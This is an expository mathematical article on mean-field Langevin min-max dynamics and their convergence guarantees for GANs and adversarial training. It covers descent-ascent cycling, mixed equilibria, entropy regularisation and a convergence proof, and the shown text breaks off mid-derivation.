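# Mean-field Langevin min-max dynamics and what they guarantee for GANs and adversarial training

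## What game do GANs and adversarial training play, and why is its equilibrium hard to reach?

In a min-max problem, one player chooses variables to minimize a quantity while an opponent chooses other variables to maximize it. Generative adversarial networks (GANs) and adversarial training both have this form. A GAN trains one network to produce images and a second to tell those images from real ones. Adversarial training fits a classifier to inputs that an attacker has altered to make it fail. In both cases, the aim is to reach an equilibrium, a pair of choices where neither side can gain by changing only its own choice.

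Mean-field Langevin min-max dynamics are one proposal for reaching the equilibrium. Each side keeps a population of candidates instead of just one, and every candidate follows its gradient with random noise added. "Mean-field" refers to the limit of infinitely many candidates. Researchers have proved that these dynamics converge exponentially fast under a strong condition on the shape of the payoff. The condition and the reasons for using populations are easiest to understand from the plain, noiseless method, which fails even on very small examples.

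### Two losses with one form

Write $V(x,y)$ for the payoff, the quantity that the learner $x$ minimises and the adversary $y$ maximises.

The original GAN comes from Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*. A generator $G_x$ with parameters $x$ turns random noise $\xi$ into an image. A discriminator $D_y$ with parameters $y$ takes an image $s$ and outputs the probability that it is real. The payoff is

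$$V(x,y)=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\text{data}}[\log D_y(s)]+\mathbb{E}_{\xi}[\log(1-D_y(G_x(\xi)))].$$

$V$ rises when the discriminator assigns high probabilities to real images and low ones to generated images, and falls when it takes generated images for real. For a fixed generator, the best discriminator outputs $a/(a+b)$ at an image with density $a$ under the data and $b$ under the generator, because this value of $D$ maximises $a\log D+b\log(1-D)$. Substituting this into $V$, Goodfellow and colleagues got $-\log 4$ plus twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the data and generator distributions, which is zero only when the two coincide. The best possible generator therefore reproduces the data distribution exactly, and the best discriminator against it outputs one half everywhere.

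That argument assumes that the discriminator $D$ and the generated distribution can be chosen freely. The game is then well behaved, since $V$ is linear in the generated density and concave in $D$. But training adjusts network weights, and $V$ generally has neither property as a function of the weights. *Generative Adversarial Nets* already acknowledges this for the generator. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that with neural networks the objective is nonconvex in the generator's parameters and nonconcave in the discriminator's, so the classical convergence conditions fail.

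In practice, the generator's objective also differs from the formula. Early in training, the discriminator rejects generated images with near certainty, so the term $\log(1-D)$ flattens and the generator receives almost no gradient. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore recommended that the generator maximise $\log D_y(G_x(\xi))$ instead. Gidel, Berard and colleagues (2018) point out in *A Variational Inequality Perspective on Generative Adversarial Networks* that the game is then no longer zero-sum. The two players no longer optimise the same function in opposite directions, so theorems about a single $V$ do not cover this game directly.

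The Wasserstein GAN is zero-sum and has a simpler payoff. Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou (2017), in *Wasserstein GAN*, replaced the discriminator's probability with an unbounded score $f_y$, which they call a critic:

$$V(x,y)=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\text{data}}[f_y(s)]-\mathbb{E}_{\xi}[f_y(G_x(\xi))].$$

The critic must be 1-Lipschitz, meaning that its output changes no faster than its input. The maximum of $V$ over all such critics equals the Wasserstein-1 distance, the smallest average distance that probability mass must move to turn the generated distribution into the real one. In an example from the paper, the data lie along a vertical line segment and the generator's output lies along a parallel segment at distance $t$. The Wasserstein-1 distance is $t$, so following its slope downward moves the generator toward the data. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is $\log 2$ for every nonzero $t$, so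 it has no slope to follow. To keep the critic roughly Lipschitz, Arjovsky and colleagues clipped each weight to the interval from −0.01 to 0.01, which they called "a clearly terrible way" to enforce the constraint. Clipping also keeps the critic's parameters in a closed and bounded set, which is useful for the theory.

Robust training has different players. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, start from a classifier with parameters $x$ and a loss $\ell$, and let an attacker add to each input $s$, with label $c$, any perturbation $\delta$ from an allowed set $\mathcal{S}$. For images, $\mathcal{S}$ typically permits a small change to every pixel. The training problem is

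$$\min_x\ \mathbb{E}_{(s,c)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}}\ \ell(x;\,s+\delta,\,c)\Big].$$

To write this in the common form, let $y$ be the list of perturbations, one for each training example. Each perturbation affects only its own example, so the maximum can move outside the average, and the problem becomes $\min_x\max_y V(x,y)$ with $V(x,y)=\mathbb{E}[\ell(x;s+\delta_s,c)]$. Mądry and colleagues approximate the attacker with projected gradient ascent, which takes repeated uphill steps on the input and returns to $\mathcal{S}$ whenever a step leaves it. They describe the learner's problem as non-convex and the attacker's as non-concave.

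### Circles and spirals

A pure equilibrium is a pair $(x^*,y^*)$ such that, for every $x$ and $y$,

$$V(x^*,y)\le V(x^*,y^*)\le V(x,y^*).$$

The duality gap measures how far a pair $(x,y)$ is from equilibrium. It equals $\max_{y'}V(x,y')-\min_{x'}V(x',y)$, the total the two players could gain by switching to best responses, and is zero exactly at equilibrium.

The obvious way to look for an equilibrium is descent-ascent, in which both players take gradient steps at once, downhill in $x$ and uphill in $y$, with step size $\eta$:

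$$x_{k+1}=x_k-\eta\nabla_xV(x_k,y_k),\qquad y_{k+1}=y_k+\eta\nabla_yV(x_k,y_k).$$

The game $V(x,y)=xy$, where $x$ and $y are single numbers, has its equilibrium at the origin. A simple GAN reduces to this game. Gidel and colleagues consider a Wasserstein GAN whose generator only multiplies its noise $\xi$ by $x$ and whose critic only multiplies its input by $y$. With data $s$, the payoff is $y\,(\mathbb{E}[s]-x\,\mathbb{E}[\xi])$, which becomes a product of two numbers after shifting and rescaling $x$, provided the noise has a nonzero mean.

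With infinitely small steps, descent-ascent becomes the flow $\dot x=-y$, $\dot y=x$. The squared distance to the origin changes at the rate $2x\dot x+2y\dot y=-2xy+2xy=0$. So the players circle the equilibrium forever at the radius where they started, a solution that the *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) on GANs works out in full. Finite steps make things worse:

$$(x-\eta y)^2+(y+\eta x)^2=(1+\eta^2)(x^2+y^2).$$

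Each step multiplies the squared distance to the equilibrium by $1+\eta^2$. At $\eta=0.1$, the squared distance grows by 1% per step, so after 1,000 steps the players are about 145 times as far from the equilibrium as when they started. A smaller step only slows the spiral. *Near-optimal Local Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent for Minimax Optimization* (2021) gives the same result for bilinear games in any dimension, where simultaneous steps diverge at every step size.

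GAN code usually alternates the updates instead, so that $y$ responds to the $x$ that has just moved. In the $xy$ game this keeps $x^2+y^2-\eta xy$ constant, so for $\eta$ below 2 the players stay on an ellipse, neither diverging nor converging. Gidel and colleagues show that the running average of their positions does converge, with its distance from the origin shrinking like $1/(\eta t)$ after $t$ steps. Under simultaneous steps, even the average diverges. *On the O(1/T) Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent in Bilinear Games* (Nan, Iyengar and colleagues, 2025) extends this result to games where each player picks probabilities over a finite list of actions. If some equilibrium gives every action positive probability, the duality gap of the averages falls like $1/T$ after $T$ alternating steps, compared with the $1/\sqrt{T}$ known for simultaneous steps. Averaging is less useful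 for neural networks, because averaging the weights of two networks gives a third network that may behave like neither.

A lookahead step also makes the toy game converge. If both players compute their gradients at the point where an ordinary step would have taken them, the squared distance is multiplied by $1-\eta^2+\eta^4$ at each step, again a decrease of about 1% at $\eta=0.1$. The $xy$ game is therefore solvable, though not by the method most people would try first. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, notes that in general, the existence of an equilibrium does not guarantee that training converges to it. Real GANs often seem to cycle, moving from one kind of sample to another without settling, and the *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* compares this to the orbit in the $xy$ game. The comparison is loose, since network training can fail in many other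 ways.

### What curvature buys

The $xy$ game is flat: with either variable fixed, the payoff is a straight line in the other. Suppose instead that $V$ is strongly convex-strongly concave. This means that for some $\alpha>0$ and at every point, $V$ curves upward in $x$ by at least $\alpha$ and downward in $y$ by at least $\alpha$:

$$\nabla^2_{xx}V\succeq\alpha I,\qquad -\nabla^2_{yy}V\succeq\alpha I.$$

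Descent-ascent then converges, and the proof is short. Cai, Mitra and colleagues (2024), in *On the Convergence of Min-Max Langevin Dynamics and Algorithm*, whose main subject is the noisy version, review it in an appendix. Write $z=(x,y)$ and let $b(z)=(-\nabla_xV,\ \nabla_yV)$ be the direction in which the players move. The derivative of $b$ is the matrix

$$J=\begin{pmatrix}-\nabla^2_{xx}V & -\nabla^2_{xy}V\\ \nabla^2_{yx}V & \nabla^2_{yy}V\end{pmatrix}.$$

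For any vector $u=(p,q)$, the two off-diagonal terms in $u^\top Ju$ cancel, because one block is minus the transpose of the other. What remains is $-p^\top\nabla^2_{xx}V\,p+q^\top\nabla^2_{yy}V\,q$, which is at most $-\alpha\|u\|^2$. Now start two copies of the flow at different points $z$ and $z'$. Integrating the bound on $J$ along the line between them gives

$$\frac{d}{dt}\|z-z'\|^2=2\langle z-z',\,b(z)-b(z')\rangle\le-2\alpha\|z-z'\|^2.$$

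The distance between the copies therefore shrinks at least as fast as $e^{-\alpha t}$, so all runs converge to a single point $z^*$, the flow's only stationary point. Both gradients are zero there, and the curvature makes $x^*$ a minimum against $y^*$ and $y^*$ a maximum against $x^*$, so $z^*$ is a pure equilibrium.

The off-diagonal blocks make the $xy$ game rotate. They are still present under strong convexity-concavity, but rotation doesn't change the players' distance from the equilibrium, and the curvature pulls them toward it as they rotate.

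The guarantee for finite steps also depends on the smoothness $L$, an upper bound on the size of all second derivatives of $V$. Cai and colleagues show that a step of size $\eta$ multiplies the squared distance between two runs by at most $1-2\eta\alpha+4\eta^2L^2$. At $\eta=\alpha/(4L^2)$ this factor is $1-\alpha^2/(4L^2)$, so the number of steps in the guarantee grows with the square of the condition number $L/\alpha$. With a condition number of 100, the guarantee requires about 40,000 steps to cut the squared distance by a factor of 2.7.

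Adding a little curvature to the toy game gives $V=xy+\tfrac{\alpha}{2}(x^2-y^2)$, and each step then multiplies the squared distance to the equilibrium by exactly $(1-\eta\alpha)^2+\eta^2$. This factor is below 1 only when $\eta<2\alpha/(1+\alpha^2)$, so the guarantee holds only for ever smaller step sizes as $\alpha$ goes to zero. At $\alpha=0.01$, any step size above about 0.02 makes the iterates spiral outward.

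### Games without a pure equilibrium

Without the right curvature, there may be no equilibrium to reach. Suppose the learner chooses $x$ to minimize $V(x,y)=(x-y)^2$ and the adversary chooses $y$ to maximize it, both from $[-1,1]$. Whenever $x\ne y$, the learner gains by moving to $y$, and whenever $x=y$, the adversary gains by moving away, so no pair is an equilibrium. The payoff is convex in $x$, but it is also convex in $y$, where an equilibrium theorem would need it to be concave. The order of play also matters in this game. If the learner commits first, its best choice is 0 and the payoff is 1, while if the adversary commits first, the payoff is 0.

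The *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* suggests that the same gap causes mode collapse, in which GANs tend to produce only a few kinds of image. When the discriminator moves first, the generator's best response is to map all noise to the one image that the discriminator scores highest. Simultaneous gradient steps do not favour either player moving first.

Farnia and Ozdaglar (2020), in *GANs May Have No Nash Equilibria*, proved that very simple GANs can lack a pure equilibrium. Their data are Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma>1$. The generator is linear and cannot stretch its standard Gaussian noise, so its output is always less spread out than the data. The result covers the original GAN and, in one dimension, the Wasserstein GAN. In a zero-sum game, the learner's half of any pure equilibrium must minimize the worst-case payoff. For the Wasserstein GAN, only the generator with mean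 zero and the largest permitted spread does this. The best critic against it is $f(s)=|s|$ (up to a constant), since real data lie further out. But against that critic the generator can lower the payoff without limit by shifting all its output to one side, so there is no pure equilibrium.

The theorem assumes that the generator can't match the data. If it can, an equilibrium exists, with a constant discriminator. Farnia and Ozdaglar consider that case of little interest, because matching a finite training set exactly means memorising it. They also show that a poor fit alone doesn't rule out an equilibrium, with an example in which a Wasserstein GAN has one even though the data are narrower than anything the generator can produce.

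Farnia and Ozdaglar also experimented with GANs of realistic size, training three standard variants on two image datasets (handwritten digits and celebrity faces) for 200,000 generator steps. They then froze the discriminator and trained the generator for another 10,000 steps. At an equilibrium, this extra training should change little. In all six runs, the generator's objective dropped quickly and the images degraded badly. This is good evidence that these GANs had not stopped at a pure equilibrium, even a local one, although it doesn't show whether one existed elsewhere. The images were fine before the freeze, which suggests that a GAN can produce good images without reaching such an equilibrium.

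### Playing distributions

Game theory's standard remedy is to let players randomise. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over a player's choices, for instance over the parameters of a network. If the learner draws $x$ from $\mu$ and the adversary independently draws $y$ from $\nu$, the expected payoff is

$$F(\mu,\nu)=\iint V(x,y)\,d\mu(x)\,d\nu(y),$$

and a mixed equilibrium is a pair of distributions from which neither player gains by deviating. The matching game above has one. The adversary plays −1 or 1 with equal probability, and the learner plays 0. Against that adversary a choice $x$ costs $x^2+1$ on average, so 0 is best. Against 0 the adversary gets $y^2$, and both of its choices are best.

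Glicksberg proved in 1952 that a mixed equilibrium always exists if the payoff is continuous and both sets of choices are compact (in Euclidean space, closed and bounded). One way to prove this is to replace each set with a finite grid, so that von Neumann's 1928 minimax theorem guarantees a mixed equilibrium. As the grids get finer, some sequence of these equilibria converges because the sets are compact, and the limit is an equilibrium of the original game because the payoff is continuous. The proof doesn't require the payoff to be convex or concave, so the theorem covers neural networks of any architecture with continuous outputs, as long as their weights stay bounded. Without that bound, there may be no equilibrium. For example, if two players can each choose any real number and the payoff is $\arctan(y-x)$, each always gains by choosing a larger number, so not even a mixed equilibrium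 exists.

In the lifted game, the players choose $\mu$ and $\nu$. If the learner averages two distributions $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$, the payoff is the average of their two payoffs, and the same holds for the adversary. So $F$ is bilinear, and therefore convex-concave, however irregular $V$ may be. Hsieh, Liu and Cevher (2018) observed in *Finding Mixed Nash Equilibria of Generative Adversarial Networks* that the lifted Wasserstein GAN is an infinite-dimensional version of a game with a payoff table, and that the same is true for any GAN objective. But like $xy$, a bilinear game has no curvature in either player's variable, so lifting secures an equilibrium but doesn't supply the curvature that made descent-ascent contract.

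Working with distributions takes three standard quantities. The entropy of a distribution with density $\rho$ measures how spread out it is:

$$H(\rho)=-\int\rho(x)\log\rho(x)\,dx.$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares two densities point by point, and is zero only when they agree:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\rho\,\|\,\nu)=\int\rho(x)\log\frac{\rho(x)}{\nu(x)}\,dx.$$

The Wasserstein distance $W_2$ measures how far mass must travel to turn one distribution into the other, by taking the best way of pairing a draw $X$ from $\rho$ with a draw $Y$ from $\nu$:

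$$W_2(\rho,\nu)=\inf_{\text{pairings}}\big(\mathbb{E}\,\|X-Y\|^2\big)^{1/2}.$$

Two distributions concentrated on single points a distance 3 apart have a $W_2$ distance of 3 and an infinite KL divergence.

Entropy-regularised methods change the lifted game by rewarding each player for entropy, which amounts to adding Gaussian noise to descent-ascent. Wang and Chizat (2024) asked in *Open problem* whether the resulting dynamics converge for every smooth payoff on a compact domain without boundary, which was unknown at the time. Cai and colleagues work with strongly convex-strongly concave payoffs. They also show that, for these payoffs, the mixed equilibrium without entropy is the single point $(x^*,y^*)$, which plain descent-ascent already finds. This fits poorly with the original motivation, because the games that need mixed strategies lack that curvature. It is therefore unclear what entropy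 and noise add, and whether the payoffs of real GANs and robust classifiers ever meet the conditions under which they provably work.

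## How does adding entropy and noise make the players converge?

In the lifted game, each player's expected payoff is linear in its own distribution. Entropy regularisation bends it. Let $X$ come from the learner's distribution $\mu$ and $Y$, independently, from the adversary's distribution $\nu$. For a temperature $\tau>0$, the regularised payoff is

$$F_\tau(\mu,\nu)=\mathbb{E}[V(X,Y)]-\tau H(\mu)+\tau H(\nu).$$

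The learner still minimises and the adversary still maximises, so each player now gains $\tau$ for every unit of entropy in its own distribution. A distribution concentrated on one point has entropy minus infinity, so both players have to spread out.

### Best responses and the duality gap

Suppose the adversary's distribution $\nu$ stays fixed, and write $\bar V_\nu(x)=\mathbb{E}_{Y\sim\nu}[V(x,Y)]$ for the payoff of a candidate $x$ averaged over the adversary's population. The learner wants $\bar V_\nu$ low and entropy high. The best compromise has a closed form, known as a Gibbs distribution:

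$$\hat\mu(x)=\frac{1}{Z_\nu}\exp\!\big(-\bar V_\nu(x)/\tau\big),$$

where $Z_\nu$ is the constant that makes the density integrate to one. To check this, take the logarithm of $\hat\mu$ and put it into the definition of the KL divergence:

$$\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\mu\,\|\,\hat\mu)=\mathbb{E}_\mu[\bar V_\nu]-\tau H(\mu)+\tau\log Z_\nu.$$

Only the first two terms on the right involve $\mu$, so minimising $F_\tau$ over $\mu$ is the same as minimising the KL divergence to $\hat\mu$, which is zero only at $\mu=\hat\mu$. The same argument with the sign reversed gives the adversary's best response, $\hat\nu(y)\propto\exp(\bar V_\mu(y)/\tau)$ with $\bar V_\mu(y)=\mathbb{E}_{X\sim\mu}[V(X,y)]$.

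The calculation also gives the size of each player's possible gain. By switching from $\mu$ to $\hat\mu$, the learner lowers $F_\tau$ by exactly $\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\mu\,\|\,\hat\mu)$. The adversary can raise it by $\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\nu\,\|\,\hat\nu)$. The duality gap of the regularised game is the sum of the two:

$$\mathrm{gap}(\mu,\nu)=\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\mu\,\|\,\hat\mu)+\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\nu\,\|\,\hat\nu).$$

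At the regularised equilibrium $(\mu^*,\nu^*)$ both terms vanish, so each distribution is the Gibbs response to the other. Game theorists call this a quantal response equilibrium. McKelvey and Palfrey defined it in 1995 for games with finitely many actions, to model players who are more likely to choose better actions but don't always choose the best one. Cai and colleagues use its natural extension to continuous actions.

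The matching game $V=(x-y)^2$ on $[-1,1]$ has no pure equilibrium, but its entropy-regularised equilibrium has a simple form. The learner's density is proportional to $e^{-x^2/\tau}$ and the adversary's to $e^{y^2/\tau}$. Both have mean zero, and substituting either into the Gibbs formula gives the other. At $\tau=0.1$, the adversary's density is about 22,000 times higher at the endpoints than in the middle, and the learner stays mostly within 0.3 of zero. As $\tau$ falls, the pair approaches the mixed equilibrium of the unregularised game.

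On unbounded domains, the Gibbs formula works only if the payoff grows fast enough. In the $xy$ game on the whole plane, the averaged payoff $x\,\mathbb{E}[Y]$ is only linear in $x$, so $e^{-x\,\mathbb{E}[Y]/\tau}$ has an infinite integral. The learner can always improve by spreading out further, so there is no regularised equilibrium.

### Noise does the work of entropy

A player can lower or raise $F_\tau$ by moving its candidates. Suppose the cost of a change is the squared distance that mass travels, as in the Wasserstein distance. The learner's direction of steepest descent then gives a candidate at $x$ the velocity

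$$-\nabla\bar V_\nu(x)-\tau\nabla\log\mu(x).$$

The first term is an ordinary gradient step against the adversary's average behaviour. The second raises entropy by pushing candidates from crowded regions into sparse ones, but computing it requires the density $\mu$ everywhere.

Random noise has the same effect on the population and needs no density. Under the second term alone, the density obeys $\partial_t\mu=\nabla\cdot(\mu\,\tau\nabla\log\mu)=\tau\Delta\mu$. This is the heat equation, which also describes how independent particles spread when each moves at random. Replacing the second term by noise gives the mean-field min-max Langevin dynamics:

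$$dX_t=-\mathbb{E}_{Y\sim\nu_t}[\nabla_xV(X_t,Y)]\,dt+\sqrt{2\tau}\,dW_t,$$
$$dY_t=\mathbb{E}_{X\sim\mu_t}[\nabla_yV(X,Y_t)]\,dt+\sqrt{2\tau}\,dW'_t.$$

Here $\mu_t$ and $\nu_t$ are the distributions of $X_t$ and $Y_t$, and $W$ and $W'$ are independent Brownian motions. Over a short time $h$, the noise adds a Gaussian increment with variance $2\tau h$ to each coordinate. A candidate's motion depends on the opponent's whole distribution rather than a single opponent, so $X_t$ and $Y_t$ stay independent if they start independent.

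With a fixed opponent, the learner's equation is Langevin sampling, a standard way to draw from a distribution whose density is known only up to a constant. Langevin sampling draws from $\pi\propto e^{-U/\tau}$ by following $-\nabla U$ and adding noise of variance $2\tau$ per unit of time. The learner's drift is $-\nabla\bar V_\nu=\tau\nabla\log\hat\mu$, so it samples from $\hat\mu$, its best response to that opponent. The adversary does the same with $\hat\nu$. But each player's target depends on the other player, so both targets move as the players do. If the motion settles, each distribution equals its target and the pair is the regularised equilibrium, but showing that it settles requires a separate argument.

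### Convergence to a target, fixed or moving

For a fixed target $\pi$, the speed of Langevin sampling depends on how two measures of error compare. One is the KL divergence. The other is the relative Fisher information, which compares the slopes of the log-densities:

$$I(\mu\,\|\,\pi)=\int\mu(x)\,\Big\|\nabla\log\frac{\mu(x)}{\pi(x)}\Big\|^2dx.$$

Along the sampling dynamics, the KL divergence to $\pi$ falls at the rate $\tau\,I(\mu_t\,\|\,\pi)$. The target satisfies a log-Sobolev inequality with constant $c>0$ if, for every distribution $\mu$,

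$$\mathrm{KL}(\mu\,\|\,\pi)\le\frac{1}{2c}\,I(\mu\,\|\,\pi).$$

The divergence then falls at a rate of at least $2\tau c$ times its current value, so it decays at least as fast as $e^{-2\tau ct}$. The inequality rules out distributions that are far from the target but where the divergence has almost no slope.

If $-\log\pi$ curves upward by at least $c$ everywhere, $\pi$ satisfies the inequality with constant $c$. Targets with several peaks can also satisfy it, but the constant shrinks exponentially in the height of the barrier between peaks divided by $\tau$, so sampling them at low temperature can take impractically long.

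The inequality fails altogether when the tails are heavy. An and Wang (2026), in *Local Algebraic Stability of Wasserstein Gradient Descent-Ascent and Mean Field Langevin Dynamics*, consider payoffs that grow only logarithmically, so that the equilibrium densities decay as a power of distance. They prove that no single exponential rate then holds for all starting points, even among those close to equilibrium, because a small error far out in the tail takes a long time to diffuse back.

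When the target moves, proving convergence takes a further argument, which convexity provides if there is only one player. Suppose one population minimises $G(\mu)-\tau H(\mu)$, where $G$ is linearly convex, meaning that its value at an average of two densities is at most the average of its values at each. The Gibbs target $\hat\mu$ again changes as $\mu$ changes. The objective falls at the rate $\tau^2I(\mu\,\|\,\hat\mu)$, which is at least $2c\tau^2\,\mathrm{KL}(\mu\,\|\,\hat\mu)$ if every target satisfies the log-Sobolev inequality with the same constant $c$. By linear convexity, the objective exceeds its minimum by at most $\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\mu\,\|\,\hat\mu)$. Together, these bounds make this excess decay like $e^{-2c\tau t}$ from any starting point. Wang and Chizat (2026), in *Local convergence of mean-field Langevin dynamics*, attribute this result to two independent papers from 2022.

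It is tempting to expect the same for two players, because the regularised payoff always has the matching property. The expected payoff is linear in each distribution and $-\tau H$ is strictly convex, so $F_\tau$ is strictly convex in $\mu$ and strictly concave in $\nu$ in the linear sense, for any $V$. That is enough to rule out a second equilibrium. But the one-player proof relied on an objective that only goes down. In the game, $F_\tau$ changes at the rate

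$$-\tau^2I(\mu\,\|\,\hat\mu)+\tau^2I(\nu\,\|\,\hat\nu),$$

and this can have either sign, since the learner pushes the payoff down while the adversary pushes it up. The duality gap is no easier to control. Its rate of change compares the learner's movement against the current adversary with the movement that would be best against the adversary's best response, and the two can point in opposite directions.

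In *Oscillating solutions to the mean-field Langevin descent-ascent flow*, Mourrat and Pillaud-Vivien (2026) construct a payoff without strong curvature for which the dynamics never converge. They explain that convergence had looked plausible because, under mild conditions, the best responses all satisfy log-Sobolev inequalities with a common constant.

### Two ways to go from one distribution to another

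The convergence proof for games uses a different kind of convexity, called displacement convexity. There are two ways to interpolate between a narrow bump of probability at $-1$ and another at $1$. Averaging their densities gives half a bump at each place, while moving the mass along the shortest path slides a whole bump from $-1$ to $1$, so that it is at $0$ halfway. A functional is displacement convex if it is convex along every path that moves mass in this second way. *Coupled Wasserstein Gradient Flows for Min-Max and Cooperative Games* (Conger, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2024) calls a functional strongly displacement convex, with constant $\lambda$, if its value at a fraction $s$ of the way along the path is below the straight-line interpolation between its endpoint values by at least $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}s(1-s)W_2^2$, where $W_2$ is the Wasserstein distance between the endpoints.

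The difference is large even for a simple functional such as the average of $U(x)=(x^2-1)^2$, where $U$ has minima at $\pm1$ and a local maximum of height 1 at 0. Averaging densities keeps the mass near the minima, so the value stays near 0. Sliding the bump from one minimum to the other takes it over the maximum, so the value rises to about 1 before falling again. The average of $U$ is linear in the distribution, so it is linearly convex for every $U$, but it is displacement convex only if $U$ is convex.

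Langevin dynamics move mass in the second way. A candidate must cross the hill to get from one valley to the other, because no gradient step removes it from one place and recreates it elsewhere. So for this flow, curvature along transport paths is the natural counterpart of the curvature that made plain descent-ascent converge.

The expected payoff has this curvature if $V$ does. Along the path between two distributions, each candidate moves in a straight line from $x$ to its partner $x'$. If $V$ curves upward in $x$ by at least $\alpha$, then at a fraction $s$ of the way, the candidate's payoff is at least $\tfrac{\alpha}{2}s(1-s)\|x-x'\|^2$ below the linear interpolation between its payoffs at $x$ and $x'$. Averaging over candidates gives strong displacement convexity with constant $\alpha$. The same argument works for the adversary's side.

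The negative entropy $-H$ is displacement convex, so adding it does no harm. But $-H$ stays constant when a distribution shifts without changing shape, so all the curvature that controls where a population is centred has to come from $V$.

Entropy and noise don't stop the cycling in the $xy$ game. The means $m_t=\mathbb{E}[X_t]$ and $n_t=\mathbb{E}[Y_t]$ obey $\dot m=-n$ and $\dot n=m$, exactly as in the noiseless game, so they circle forever at any temperature. Meanwhile, each player's variance grows by $2\tau$ per unit of time.

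*Monotone Multispecies Flows* (Conger, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2025) proves that lifting a game to distributions neither adds nor removes this curvature. Its condition, strong monotonicity, requires the players' velocities to bring any two copies of the game together at a rate of at least $\lambda$. For a zero-sum game with a smooth payoff, this is equivalent to the payoff being strongly convex-strongly concave. A game meets the condition if and only if its lifted version without entropy does, with the same $\lambda$. The lifted condition implies the original one because it also covers distributions concentrated on single points.

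Adding entropy doesn't get around this, since one can replace the points with narrow bumps of equal shape, whose entropy terms cancel. The condition can still hold on a restricted set of distributions, for instance only broad ones. The same paper simulates an almost monotone game in which diffusion keeps enough of the population in the monotone region for the dynamics to converge. The result is encouraging, but no theorem in the paper covers it.

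### The convergence theorem

With strong curvature, the dynamics do converge. The theorem of Cai and colleagues assumes that $V$ is four times continuously differentiable, that it is strongly convex-strongly concave with constant $\alpha$, and that its second derivatives are at most $L$ in size. Both players choose from all of $\mathbb{R}^d$. They start from independent distributions that have densities and finite second moments, and the temperature can be any positive number. Let

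$$I_t=I(\mu_t\,\|\,\hat\mu_t)+I(\nu_t\,\|\,\hat\nu_t)$$

be the total Fisher information between the players and their current best responses. Then for all $t\ge0$,

$$I_t\le e^{-2\alpha t}I_0,\qquad \mathrm{gap}(\mu_t,\nu_t)\le\frac{\tau^2}{2\alpha}\,e^{-2\alpha t}I_0.$$

The proof parallels one for the noiseless game, where the squared speed $\|b(z)\|^2$ of the players changes at the rate $2\,b^\top Jb$, with $J$ the derivative of the velocity field $b$. This rate is at most $-2\alpha\|b\|^2$ by the same bound on $J$ that made descent-ascent contract, so the players slow down exponentially even while they rotate. In the lifted game, a learner's candidate at $x$ moves with velocity $-\tau\nabla\log(\mu/\hat\mu)$ once we replace the noise with its equivalent flow. The mean squared speed of the two populations is then $\tau^2I_t$, which explains why Fisher information is the right quantity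 to track.

Differentiating $I_t$ produces many terms, including effects of each player's movement on the other's target. The mixed derivatives of $V$ appear once from each player with opposite signs and cancel, as in the noiseless case. Two non-positive terms remain. One measures how differently the log-densities of the players and their targets curve, and the proof simply drops it. The other is $-2\tau$ times the average of

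$$\Big(\nabla\log\frac{\mu_t}{\hat\mu_t}\Big)^{\!\top}\big(-\nabla^2\log\hat\mu_t\big)\Big(\nabla\log\frac{\mu_t}{\hat\mu_t}\Big),$$

plus the same expression for the adversary. Since $-\log\hat\mu_t$ equals $\bar V_{\nu_t}/\tau$ up to a constant, it curves upward by at least $\alpha/\tau$. The temperature cancels, and $I_t$ falls at a rate of at least $2\alpha I_t$. The same curvature gives every target a log-Sobolev constant of $\alpha/\tau$, which turns the bound on $I_t$ into one on the KL divergences, and the duality gap is $\tau$ times their sum.

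A small gap also means that the players are close to equilibrium. Cai and colleagues show that

$$\frac{\alpha}{2}\big(W_2(\mu,\mu^*)^2+W_2(\nu,\nu^*)^2\big)\le\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\mu\,\|\,\mu^*)+\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\nu\,\|\,\nu^*)\le\mathrm{gap}(\mu,\nu).$$

The first inequality is Talagrand's inequality, which follows from the log-Sobolev inequality for the equilibrium distributions. The second holds because the gap is at least what the players would gain by switching to best responses if each faced the other's equilibrium distribution.

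Neither the temperature nor the smoothness $L$ appears in the rate. They enter through the starting point. If both players start from a Gaussian with mean zero and variance $\tau^2/L^2$ in each coordinate, the bound becomes

$$\mathrm{gap}(\mu_t,\nu_t)\le\frac{e^{-2\alpha t}}{2\alpha}\Big(2d(\tau^2+L^2)+L^2\|z^*\|^2\Big),$$

where $z^*$ is the pure equilibrium of the game without entropy. The number of parameters $d$ only multiplies the starting value. Going from one parameter per player to a million, with $\|z^*\|$ unchanged, adds at most about $7/\alpha$ to the time needed for a given gap.

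High dimension matters more for what the players converge to. The regularised equilibrium is a blurred version of $z^*$, and the mean squared distance of its samples from $z^*$ is at most $2\tau d/\alpha$. This bound grows with $d$ because the noise adds up across coordinates. With a million parameters per player and $\tau/\alpha=10^{-4}$, it is 200. Keeping the samples close to $z^*$ in total distance therefore requires lowering the temperature as the networks grow.

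In the setting of the theorem, the players would converge even without the noise, at least as fast as $e^{-\alpha t}$ in distance. Adding entropy changes what they converge to, from a pair of points to a pair of distributions. A designer might want those distributions for their own sake. Cai and colleagues also suggest that a method could approach the equilibrium without entropy by solving a sequence of regularised games, each penalising departures from the last solution. With strong curvature, though, plain descent-ascent already finds that equilibrium.

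### Two copies with the same noise

A shorter proof gives convergence in Wasserstein distance, even if all candidates start at one point, where the Fisher information is infinite. It compares two copies of the dynamics, $(X,Y)$ and $(X',Y')$, that have different starting distributions but the same Brownian motions. Subtracting the equation for $X'$ from the one for $X$ cancels the noise, and likewise for $Y$ and $Y'$, so the differences follow ordinary differential equations.

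Each drift contains an average over the opponent's distribution. If the pair $(X,X')$ is independent of the pair $(Y,Y')$, one can take these averages together with the average over the candidates themselves. Writing $Z=(X,Y)$ and $Z'=(X',Y')$, this gives

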